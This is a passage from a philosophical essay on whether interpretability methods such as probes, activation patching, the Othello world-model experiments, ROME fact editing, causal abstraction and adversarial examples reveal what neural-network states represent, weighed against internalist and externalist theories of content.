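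Researchers could avoid relying on known answers by training a second network to rebuild the activations from the description, and rewarding descriptions that let it do so accurately. But then the words might stop meaning what they mean in English. If the describer always wrote "teapot" for W, and the second network learned to turn "teapot" back into W, the pair would score perfectly whatever W represented. To prevent this, the researchers would have to keep the describer's use of words close to ordinary English, which again relies on an outside standard.

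A model may also be able to report on its own activations. Williams and colleagues discuss experiments at Anthropic in which Lindsey inserted patterns into a model's activations and examined what the model reported about them. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish detecting that someone has changed an internal state from having access to what the changed state is about. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald show that Lindsey's results establish only detection. Even a correct report would not explain what gives the state its content. A person who truthfully says "I'm thinking about water" doesn't settle whether the thought is about H2O because of its history or because of its present role.

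### Whether naming assumes externalism

Cappelen and Dever treated the visualisation of what parts of a network respond to as a vertical approach. But someone could argue that naming components is externalist without admitting it:

1. Investigators name a component after the things that activate it.
2. Those things, such as bridges and texts about bridges, are outside the network.
3. So investigators assume that a component's content depends on its relation to things outside the network.

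The first two steps are true, and they apply equally to probes. The third doesn't follow, because the match may be only evidence of the component's content, not the source of it. An internalist can say that a component's internal role fixes its content, and that showing the network pictures of bridges is a good way to discover that role.

The names themselves are harder for an internalist to accept. "Golden Gate Bridge" refers to a particular bridge in California. If Twin Earth had an identical model and its own bridge, investigators there would use the same name for a different bridge, so the names have wide contents. Chalmers suggests that investigators could instead use narrow contents, or nearly narrow descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". He thinks this would usually lose little explanatory power. For the bridge, they might write "the long red suspension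 bridge in the city these texts describe", which would be almost as useful to an engineer.

The practice doesn't clearly favour externalism either, because the outside facts an investigator uses may not be the ones that fix the content. In the two-hospital story, the networks were identical, but the first hospital's learned from biopsies and the second's from referrals to surgery. Suppose an investigator at the first hospital borrows the second hospital's network and fits a probe to its activations, using biopsy results as labels. The probe works perfectly, since both networks produce the same activations, and the investigator names the state "cancer". If training fixes content, the state represents referral, and the name is wrong. The investigator used outside facts, but they were about the first hospital's patients, not the cases used to train the network.

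## Evidence from changing internal states

A probe can detect information that the rest of a network does not use. Researchers test whether a network uses a state by intervening, or deliberately changing the state and observing what else changes. For example, researchers amplified Claude's Golden Gate Bridge component. Interventions are the strongest evidence for vertical explanations because they test whether a state has the effects that the explanation predicts. They are therefore directly relevant to the use principle.

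### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, recalls facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". The procedure has four steps:

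1. *Clean run.* Give the model the prompt, record all its activations and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. *Corrupted run.* Give it the same prompt, but add random noise to the numbers that encode "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. *Restored run.* Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer put back the activations from the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
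4. *Measured effect.* Compare the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

effect of the restored state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the average probability of the right word from about 27 to 8.5 per cent, a drop of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered an average of 8.7 points, nearly half the drop. The decisive token was sometimes an earlier one, such as "Windows" in "Windows Media Player".

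GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so it computes the state at "Needle" before it reaches "is in downtown". The state therefore can't be an answer to a question about location. It might carry the identity of the tower, a bundle of facts about it or only a link to the word "Seattle", and restoring any of these would make "Seattle" more probable. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers have to make a more specific change to the state and predict a more specific result.

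### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a small language model trained on games of Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The model received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and had to predict a legal next move. Nothing in the lists indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

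After the network was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened on square C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

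They then looked for the board in the activations. A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time. At its best, a probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. On an untrained network, it was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. Since the extra layer helped so little on the untrained network, the probe was probably not working out the board by itself.

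To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and repeatedly nudged the activations to raise the probability the probe gave to the disc there being the other colour. They had to do this at several successive layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the network uses these states to choose moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board, even where they would be illegal on the real one.

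They scored each case by counting errors. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored the network's unedited predictions against the altered board. Every illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and at least about 94 per cent of cases must have had none. The edits worked even better on boards that no legal game could produce, which can't have appeared in the network's training data.

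Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the first linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Black moves on odd turns and white on even ones, so the direction that corresponds to "black" on one turn corresponds to "white" on the next, and no single set of linear weights can identify the colour on every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent with the old labels. Nanda and colleagues could then edit the network's representation of the board by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations.

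| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, possible board | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: flip a disc, impossible board | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These results are hard to explain unless the network keeps track of the board and uses it to choose moves, but they don't show that it always does so in the same way. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, the network had often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where their probes could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, it may be able to use a shortcut. Edits to the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average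 of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use the board even if it also uses a shortcut.

How the network uses the board also depends on its training. Li and colleagues altered one disc at a time and measured how much each change affected the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, almost only the discs that made the move legal mattered. In a network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as they would to a player trying to win.

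In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on Othello and matched the models' internal states to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy without labelled examples. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one small network, though Yuan and Søgaard only read the states and did not change them.

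### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues also changed a model's weights so that it would complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Chalmers cites this as work on what he calls propositional interpretability, the attempt to find out which whole claims a system represents and whether it believes them or wants them to be true. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

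The editing method, called ROME, treats one table of weights in a middle layer, *W*, as a memory. When the model processes a name, it produces a list of numbers, the key *k*. Multiplying *W* by the key gives another list, the value *v*, which carries facts about the named thing to later layers. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key for "Eiffel Tower", *k*\*, by averaging over many short texts that end with the name.
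2. Search for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model complete a sentence about the tower's location with "Rome".
3. Change *W* so that it turns *k*\* into *v*\*:

new *W* = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)*u*ᵀ / (*u*ᵀ*k*\*)

Here *u* is the tower's key after an adjustment for how keys vary in ordinary text. If we multiply the new table by *k*\*, the last part of the formula cancels, leaving *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*, as intended. For any other key *k*, the output shifts by the same correction multiplied by *u*ᵀ*k* / *u*ᵀ*k*\*. This fraction is close to zero for keys that have little in common with the tower's, so the model's facts about most other things should stay the same.

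Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 such false statements on GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in 100 per cent of cases with the original wording and 96.4 per cent with a different wording. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it preferred the true answer in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before. The edit did more than attach the word "Rome" to one sentence, since the edited model also wrote that the Eiffel Tower was "right across from St. Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy."

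But the edit worked in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change its answers about Seattle's iconic landmark. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that the edit to the tower's location took effect only when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When prompted about Rome's famous sights, the model named the Colosseum, and when prompted about Paris, it still placed the tower there. Another edit changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English, but the model again gave it as French when the prompt identified her by one of her films.

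The formula explains why. A prompt about Rome doesn't produce the tower's key, so *W* passes on nearly the same facts as before the edit. The formula also suggests why edits sometimes have unintended effects, since things with similar keys share part of the correction. In the post's experiment, an edit that made a model say that cheese comes from something other than milk also affected some kinds of cheese, such as cheddar, but not "fromage", the French word for cheese.

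If someone came to believe that Rome was in France, they would also conclude that the Colosseum was in France. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a test for such connected changes. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, on this test, typical editing methods made only about 62.5 per cent of the connected changes they should have made and spoiled about 64.7 per cent of the facts they should have left alone.

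Some single ROME edits ruined the whole model. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced these collapses to irregularities in the program that carried out the edits. With a corrected program, the collapses stopped, even after long series of edits. The edits still don't work in both directions, because the corrected program also changes only what the model does with one key.

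These failures suggest that the edited state links the Eiffel Tower's name to Rome, rather than having the content that the tower is in Rome. A state with that content should also help the model say what is in Rome. The unedited model may also contain only such links, one from the tower to Paris and another from Paris to the tower, which it could have learned from different sentences. Something we would count as one belief in a person might then have two or more vehicles in the model.

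### Causal abstraction

An algorithm implies many predictions about what will happen if someone changes an internal state. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses these predictions to define what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can pair its variables with states of the network so that changing a variable and changing its paired state have matching results. Researchers usually test this by taking the value a variable has for one input, inserting it while the algorithm processes another input, and doing the same with the paired state in the network.

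Suppose that the task is to add three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. The algorithm first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then outputs *S* + *c*. Two tiny networks also add the numbers correctly. Each has two internal units, *x* and *y*, and outputs *x*/2 + *y*:

- Network A: *x* = 2(*a* + *b*) and *y* = *c*
- Network B: *x* = 2(*a* + *c*) and *y* = *b*

The hypothesis is that *x* is paired with *S* and is always twice as large. For the input 1, 2, 3, the algorithm has *S* = 3 and outputs 6. For the input 4, 5, 9, it has *S* = 9 and outputs 18. If we run it on the first input but insert *S* from the second, it outputs 9 + 3 = 12. A network that carries out this algorithm should also output 12 when we run it on the first input but insert *x* from the second.

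| | *x* for 1, 2, 3 | *y* for 1, 2, 3 | *x* for 4, 5, 9 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 6 | 3 | 18 | 18/2 + 3 = **12** |
| Network B | 8 | 2 | 26 | 26/2 + 2 = **15** |

The swap supports the hypothesis for A and refutes it for B, even though the two networks' ordinary outputs are identical. One successful swap is weak evidence, because network B would also have output 12 by coincidence if the second input had been 4, 5, 6. Researchers therefore test many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's.

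### Content from a causal role

Geiger and colleagues argue that a state's role in an algorithm can capture its content, at least in some cases. Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of things, such as two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that either both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the shapes match, then whether the facial expressions match, and finally whether those two results are the same.

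If we already know that the inputs represent shapes and faces and that the output represents yes or no, the variable for the second pair meets Harding's three criteria for representation. It carries information about whether the two faces have the same expression, the algorithm uses this information to reach its answer, and the variable can be wrong. For example, if both faces are smiling and an investigator sets the variable to "different", the final answer will normally be wrong too. Geiger and colleagues suggest that if a network carries out this algorithm, the network state paired with the variable has the same content.

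This is a good argument that internal organisation contributes to content, since the state's role explains why it represents sameness and not, say, the number of smiles. But the role doesn't explain why the state is about faces. That comes from the assumption about the inputs, and Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave open how inputs and outputs get their contents. They also don't commit to the stronger view that a state's causal role is all there is to its content.

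Errors are a further difficulty. Suppose the network compares faces correctly except that it treats one particular frown and one particular smile as the same. We would like to say that its state misrepresents those two faces. However, an algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. If we prefer the algorithm that fits best, the state means "the same, or else that frown with that smile", and the network has made no mistake. This is the problem of the frog whose state might be about flies or bees. Geiger and colleagues reply that the simpler algorithm, without the exception, may give the better explanation even though it is slightly less accurate, because it is more likely to predict new cases or because the larger system treats the exception as an error and tends to correct it. The second reason depends on how the system learns, which its present causal structure may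 not reveal.

### Too many algorithms fit

A variable rarely corresponds to a single unit in networks that are trained rather than built by hand. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that had learned the task with the two pairs. Earlier research had found no group of its units that matched the algorithm's variables, but a match appeared after a rotation of the activation space, which replaces single units with directions that combine several units. So some redescription of the activations seems necessary, which raises the question of how much to allow.

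Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any redescription that loses no information, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
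4. The network has enough units and layers, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's steps to fit into it.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Most of these plausibly hold for large language models, at least approximately. The second is especially important because it means the activations still identify the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore recover the input, run the algorithm itself and produce activations that make the network output the required answer.

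Network B illustrates the trick. Give it a third unit, *z* = *c*, which has no effect on its output. We now pair *S* with the combination *x*/2 + *y* − *z*, which always equals *a* + *b*, instead of with *x*. For the input 1, 2, 3, this is 8/2 + 2 − 3 = 3. To swap in the value 9 from the other input while leaving *y* and *z* alone, we have to set *x* to 20, because 20/2 + 2 − 3 = 9. The network then outputs 20/2 + 2 = 12, which matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

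The test now seems to show that B adds *a* and *b* first, although B still adds *a* and *c* first. This happens because the mapping uses *z*, which B ignores, to calculate what to put into *x*. The mapping uses only addition, subtraction and halving, so even simple mappings can mislead. But researchers commonly allow only rotations, and no rotation of *x*, *y* and *z* would make the algorithm pass every swap.

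Sutter and colleagues found that the problem also arises in practice. They gave language models prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the one that hasn't yet appeared in the last sentence. With a flexible mapping, it matched untrained language models with random weights in 100 per cent of swaps. It could also be matched to small trained models that fail at the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds.

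The result is similar to Hewitt and Liang's finding that a powerful probe can learn a task by itself, but it is more troubling because many researchers turned to interventions to avoid that weakness. If they have to train a mapping before they know which state to change, the mapping can learn the task too.

Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. Chalmers replied that, to carry out a computation, a system must have separate parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is stronger than Putnam's and Searle's arguments because it applies even to definitions that require matching causes and effects.

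### Simpler mappings and new cases

One reply is to allow only certain mappings, usually linear ones. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear mappings approached a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's ability at the task. We would expect this from a method that detects what a model has learned. However, linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

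The restriction is also hard to justify in general. Neural networks don't have to encode everything linearly, and some small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols don't. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such exception in a large language model, but researchers who look only for linear codes are unlikely to find nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case and admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination towards linear codes. An independent theory of which states are representations could also narrow down the mappings, but causal abstraction would then depend on a theory of content and couldn't provide one by itself.

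Another reply is to require the match to hold in new cases, because a mapping that has found something the model uses should work there too. When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it did badly. It had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable.

Geiger and colleagues prefer this approach. They allow any mapping to support the claim that a network carries out an algorithm, but they deny that every such claim explains much. If a child succeeds with shapes and faces because she compares two results of the kind "same" or "different", she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a language model would handle altered versions of a task, such as checking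 whether a price lies between two limits when the currency is unfamiliar.

This second reply is more convincing because researchers can test it without first settling how networks encode information. It also gives different results for the two cases. The Othello edits need only a simple addition, and similar edits worked on boards that can't occur in a real game. The Eiffel Tower edit works with new wordings but fails when the prompt starts from Rome. The evidence that the Othello network represents a board is therefore much better than the evidence that the edited language model represents the tower as being in Rome.

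### The same edit in a duplicate

Suppose two chains of shops compete for 64 sites in a town, and their contests happen to follow the rules of Othello. A chain that holds both ends of an unbroken row of shops takes over its rival's shops in between, and it may only open a shop where it will capture at least one of its rival's. A network trained on records of these contests ends up with the same weights as the Othello network, by the same kind of coincidence as in the story of the two hospitals.

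Adding the direction for "mine" has the same effect on both networks' outputs. We would naturally say that one network treats a disc as belonging to the player about to move, and that the other treats a shop as belonging to the chain about to expand. Patching, editing and swapping can't distinguish between these descriptions.

An internalist can reply that both networks represent each of 64 positions as empty, held by the side about to move, or held by the other side. This shared content explains every result in the table of Othello edits without reference to discs or shops.

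An externalist will answer that a network's state can be wrong about a disc even when no shop has changed hands, so the contents must differ. But the original experiment is an awkward example for this view, because a computer generated the 20 million games at random and nobody played them with real discs. The network's states might be about positions in an abstract game or only about lists of moves, and we can't tell which by editing them.

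Researchers could connect the network to a robot that places discs on a real board. After an edit to the network's internal state, the robot might place a disc where the rules forbid it. That would be some reason to say that the edited state was about that board. But if the same weights controlled a machine that opens and closes shops, the same edit would cause a mistake about a shop.

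## Evidence from training history and changed surroundings

Probes and interventions examine a network as it is now. Externalists hold that content also depends on how the network came to be that way and on what surrounds it, and researchers can study both. Some compare copies of a network saved during training or train it again without certain texts. Others test a finished network on inputs that separate two properties that occurred together in training. If horizontal explanation is right, this work should reveal something about content that the network's present states don't determine.

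### Following components through training

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed the components of sparse autoencoders through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They used copies of each model from seven points in training, between step 0, when the weights were still random, and the last step, 143,000. The method has four steps:

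1. Fit a separate autoencoder to each of four layers in every copy.
2. Run the same 20,000 tokens through every copy and record how strongly each component responds to each token.
3. Pair up components in successive copies so that their responses correlate as well as possible, and reject any pair with a correlation below 0.5.
4. Count a component as persistent if its chain of matches holds in at least four of the six copies after step 0.

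The smaller model had 51 persistent components and the larger one had 49, while thousands of others appeared and then disappeared. By step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, 73 per cent of the smaller model's persistent components and 59 per cent of the larger model's already existed. The smaller model still predicted text very badly at that point.

To find out how much the finished models depended on these components, Stecher and colleagues simultaneously replaced each component's activity with its average and measured the rise in prediction error in nats. A rise of 1 nat means that the probability given to the correct next token typically falls to about 37 per cent of what it was. They then did the same to two control groups of about the same size. The first contained shorter-lived components that, like the persistent ones, were active across the contexts of many narrower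 components, and the second contained narrow components that were active about as often as the persistent ones.

| Components removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | **+0.90** | **+0.52** |
| Broad but shorter-lived | +0.57 | +0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | +0.24 |

In the larger model, the persistent components clearly matter most. In the smaller one, the margins of error for the persistent group (0.51 to 1.26) and the shorter-lived group (0.27 to 0.90) overlap, so the difference is less certain.

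However, a component's importance to a model doesn't show what the component represents. In the study's appendix, a language model found reasonably clear labels for 32 of the smaller model's 51 persistent components, such as one for words like "However" and "Despite" at the start of a sentence. Removing all 32 raised the smaller model's loss by only 0.001 nats. The other 19 respond mostly to things like unreadable characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, and removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats. The components that the smaller model most depends on therefore seem to concern how computers store text, if they concern anything, and not what the text is about.

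The date a component appeared doesn't establish what it represents either, because a teleosemanticist also needs to know why training kept it. About a third of the persistent components were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. This is compatible with teleosemantics, since selection can preserve something that arose by chance, as it does with mutations. But the study provides little evidence about what each component was preserved for, beyond the finding that components with broad patterns of activity survived far more often than narrow ones.

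The matching method also limits what the study can show about changes in content. It treats a component as the same one over time only if it keeps responding to similar tokens. If a component gradually stopped responding to rivers and started responding to banks, the method would probably record that one component disappeared and another appeared.

Stecher and colleagues took the persistent components in the finished model and restored the directions they had at step 1,000, so that they affected later layers as they would have then. This raised the loss by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than removing the components did. So what activates a component settles early, but its effect on the rest of the network settles much later. By the information principle, many of these components had roughly their final content by step 1,000, whereas by the use principle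 they acquired it much later.

### Tracing outputs to training examples

Data attribution tries to find the training examples that are responsible for a particular output. The direct method would be to remove one example, train the model again and see whether the output changes, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. Researchers instead estimate the result with an influence function:

influence = *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(example)

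Here *g* lists how the error on a text would change if each weight were slightly larger, and *H* describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. The simplest methods leave out *H*, multiply the lists for the output and the training sentence item by item, and add up the products. Suppose a network has three weights, and *g* is (2, −1, 0) for the output and (1, −1, 3) for a training sentence. The influence is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, which is positive, so a training step that makes the sentence more probable also makes the output more probable. For a sentence with the list (−1, 1, 0), the influence is −3, so training on it makes the output less probable.

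Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these estimates pick out relevant examples. They trained a language model on Wikipedia and asked it about 3,221 facts that it could reasonably have learned from the text, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It got 20.5 per cent right, or about 660. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact the first model had learned, and those that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. A second model, trained on the remaining text, failed on only 261 of the 660 facts. It must have got the others right from less direct evidence, or from sentences that the filter missed.

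For each of the 261 facts that did depend on the deleted sentences, one of the best methods ranked sentences by influence. On average, only 19 per cent of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, as we would expect the most influential examples to do, and 66 per cent mentioned just one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Results for grammar were better but varied a good deal. Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant, as "the boy hurt his knee" is to learning "the boy hurt himself".

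Earlier tests conflict over whether influence functions find the right texts better than keyword search does. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that those tests differed in their texts, questions and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell why their results conflict. Its own test uses invented facts, which a model can only have learned from the documents that state them.

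Data attribution measures how training sentences influence the probability of a model's output. Even a perfect method would not give externalists what they might hope for, which is a way to trace the model's word "Warsaw" back to the sentences that give it its reference. According to the theory of names, that reference depends on which earlier uses the word continues. If a million sentences use "Warsaw" for the same city, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has almost no influence. Yet together they are the reason the word refers to Warsaw. A sentence can also have a large influence on an answer without helping to fix what any of the answer's words mean, for example by making the phrase "capital of" more probable.

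Attribution works better as evidence about what an internal part does. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traced induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated patterns, to the training examples that most influenced them. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head raises the probability of "B". The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including computer code, mathematical markup and a string of nonsense that repeated "Aczg". When Chen and colleagues trained small Pythia models without these examples, which made up at most a tenth of the data, induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated the examples, the heads formed sooner. Deleting or repeating the same number of random examples made little difference.

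This is close to the historical evidence that teleosemantics relies on, since it indicates what training rewarded the heads for doing. It agrees with researchers' earlier conclusions from observing the heads. But the heads eventually became about equally strong with or without the special examples, so those examples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. The history therefore supports the general claim that training selected the heads for continuing patterns, but not a claim that ties their function to particular documents.

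### Shortcuts and altered images

Training rewards a classifier for using any property that correlates with the label. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the classifier can succeed by detecting grass, which researchers call a shortcut. Nobody will notice the shortcut until someone tests the classifier on a cow somewhere else, such as a beach.

Classifiers use some properties of images that people cannot see. An adversarial image is one altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks were responding to real patterns in the photographs, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as flaws in the networks. By "features" they meant properties of the images, not parts of the network. In a task with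 two classes, let *y* be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let *f*(*x*) measure how strongly image *x* has some property. The property is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is useful but non-robust if that average drops below zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each image.

Their main experiment went as follows:

1. Take a photograph of a dog and choose another class, such as "cat".
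2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat". People still see a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and treat every other training photograph in the same way.
4. Train a new classifier on these photographs and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

Almost all the training labels look wrong to a person. In one version of the experiment, each image's new class was chosen at random. In another, it depended on the old class, so all dogs might be labelled cats and all cats ships. The table shows how often the new classifiers correctly labelled photographs from two standard collections.

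| Training photographs | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The last row is the most striking, because a classifier that had learned from what people can see in those photographs would call dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The new classifiers must have learned faint patterns that the alterations added, and those patterns must also help to identify real cats.

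Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) complicated this conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used four methods to train networks on images that contained only non-robust patterns. One method used labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done. The other three did not, and in one of these the network learned to fill in hidden parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10, robust patterns always gave at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, but with one method non-robust patterns gave only 31 per cent. The non-robust patterns seem to be shortcuts that help mainly when a network learns from labels.

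Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different explanation. When a network represents more properties than it has units, their directions overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can add up these small effects. Suppose that 200 directions each overlap with the direction for "cat" by 0.05. If an alteration raises each of them by 0.1, each adds only 0.005 to "cat", but together they add 200 × 0.005 = 1. In tiny networks that represented 100 properties with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more overlap generally made attacks more effective, and that training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. Their evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet measure or control the overlap there.

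Both explanations may be partly right. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), training on attacked images makes a network stop using non-robust patterns. It then has fewer properties to represent and needs less overlap.

### What the stop-sign detector detects

These experiments bear on the stop-sign detector that Cappelen and Dever imagine, whose light stays off when tape on a sign removes the complicated property S. Calling this a misclassification assumes that the light represents stop signs. If it represents S, the light is correctly off, and the tape only shows that the network was tracking S all along.

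The theories of content disagree about the taped sign:

| What fixes the content | What the light represents | The light stays off |
|---|---|---|
| The labels on the training photographs | Stop signs | Error |
| The strongest correlation | S | Correct |
| What the light is used for, such as braking | Stop signs | Error |
| What training selected the network to detect | Disputed | Disputed |

Training rewarded the network for detecting S, but only because S was correlated with the label "stop sign", so the last row is disputed. The frog example, in which bees occasionally trigger the frog's state, raises the same problem.

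I think the best case for reading the light as being about stop signs comes from comparing detectors.

 

Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same photographs can end up making slightly different distinctions if the training involves chance, so that one responds to S and the other to a different property, T. Suppose the first network's light blinks at a snow-covered stop sign and the second's does not. If the lights represent S and T, both may be right, and a carmaker that replaces one network with the other has changed what the light represents. If both lights represent stop signs, they disagree and the second is wrong. Anyone choosing between the networks would describe the case in this second way.

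This argument is about the light, whose role depends on labels and drivers. An internal state a few layers earlier might still represent S, or just a red patch with straight edges. The network could have correctly detected S and given a wrong answer about the sign for that reason.

S has to be something that the training photographs shared and that explains why the network learned to respond as it did. If S were simply whatever turns the light on, the light could never be wrong about it, and S would not be a serious candidate for its content. Suppose that a slightly altered photograph of a tree turns the light on. Whether the light is wrong may then depend on how the alteration worked. If Ilyas and colleagues' explanation applies, the alteration may have added a real pattern that usually accompanies stop signs, so the light is right if it represents S but wrong if it represents stop signs.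 If Gorton and Lewis's explanation applies, the alteration may have activated many unrelated directions that overlap with the one for S. The light is then wrong on either reading, because the photograph contains neither S nor a stop sign. An investigator would have to look inside the network to find out which had happened.

### Evidence without content

On what Cappelen and Dever call the No-Content-Just-Evidence view, the light has no content, so the dispute about S would not arise. A driver could treat a blink merely as evidence of a stop sign, as a falling barometer is evidence of rain, and the bank could treat Lucie's score the same way.

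Cappelen and Dever's reply about coincidence also applies to the light. Training shows only that most of the positive photographs had S and most of the negative ones did not, and adversarial images show how easily S and stop signs can occur without each other. Cappelen and Dever also suspect that a full theory of evidence and reliability for such systems would be very close to a theory of content.

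The first part of this reply does not prove enough, because engineers, like the bank, can test the network on new cases. If the network were wrong about more than 1 per cent of the photographs it will be given, its chance of classifying 1,000 randomly chosen ones correctly would be less than 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Such a test gives no evidence about signs with tape on them unless it includes some. But evidence can be good in ordinary conditions even if it fails in unusual ones, as a barometer does in a pressurised cabin.

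Deciding that the light means "stop sign" would not make it more reliable, either. A driver who accepts Cappelen and Dever's theory still has to find out how often the light is right, so the problem of coincidence is as serious for people who believe in content as for those who don't.

Their suspicion that the two theories would merge is also doubtful, because evidence is much less specific than content. A blink is evidence of a stop sign, but also of a road junction, a nearby car and a working light bulb. A theory of evidence doesn't have to single out one of these as what the blink is about. The drawback is that if the blink is only evidence, it can't be false, even when it misleads a driver. Likewise, Lucie could complain that her score misled the bank, but not that it was false. That may be acceptable for a detector or a credit scorer. It is harder to accept for a chatbot, since we usually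 have to understand its sentences before we can tell what they might be evidence for.

### When content changes

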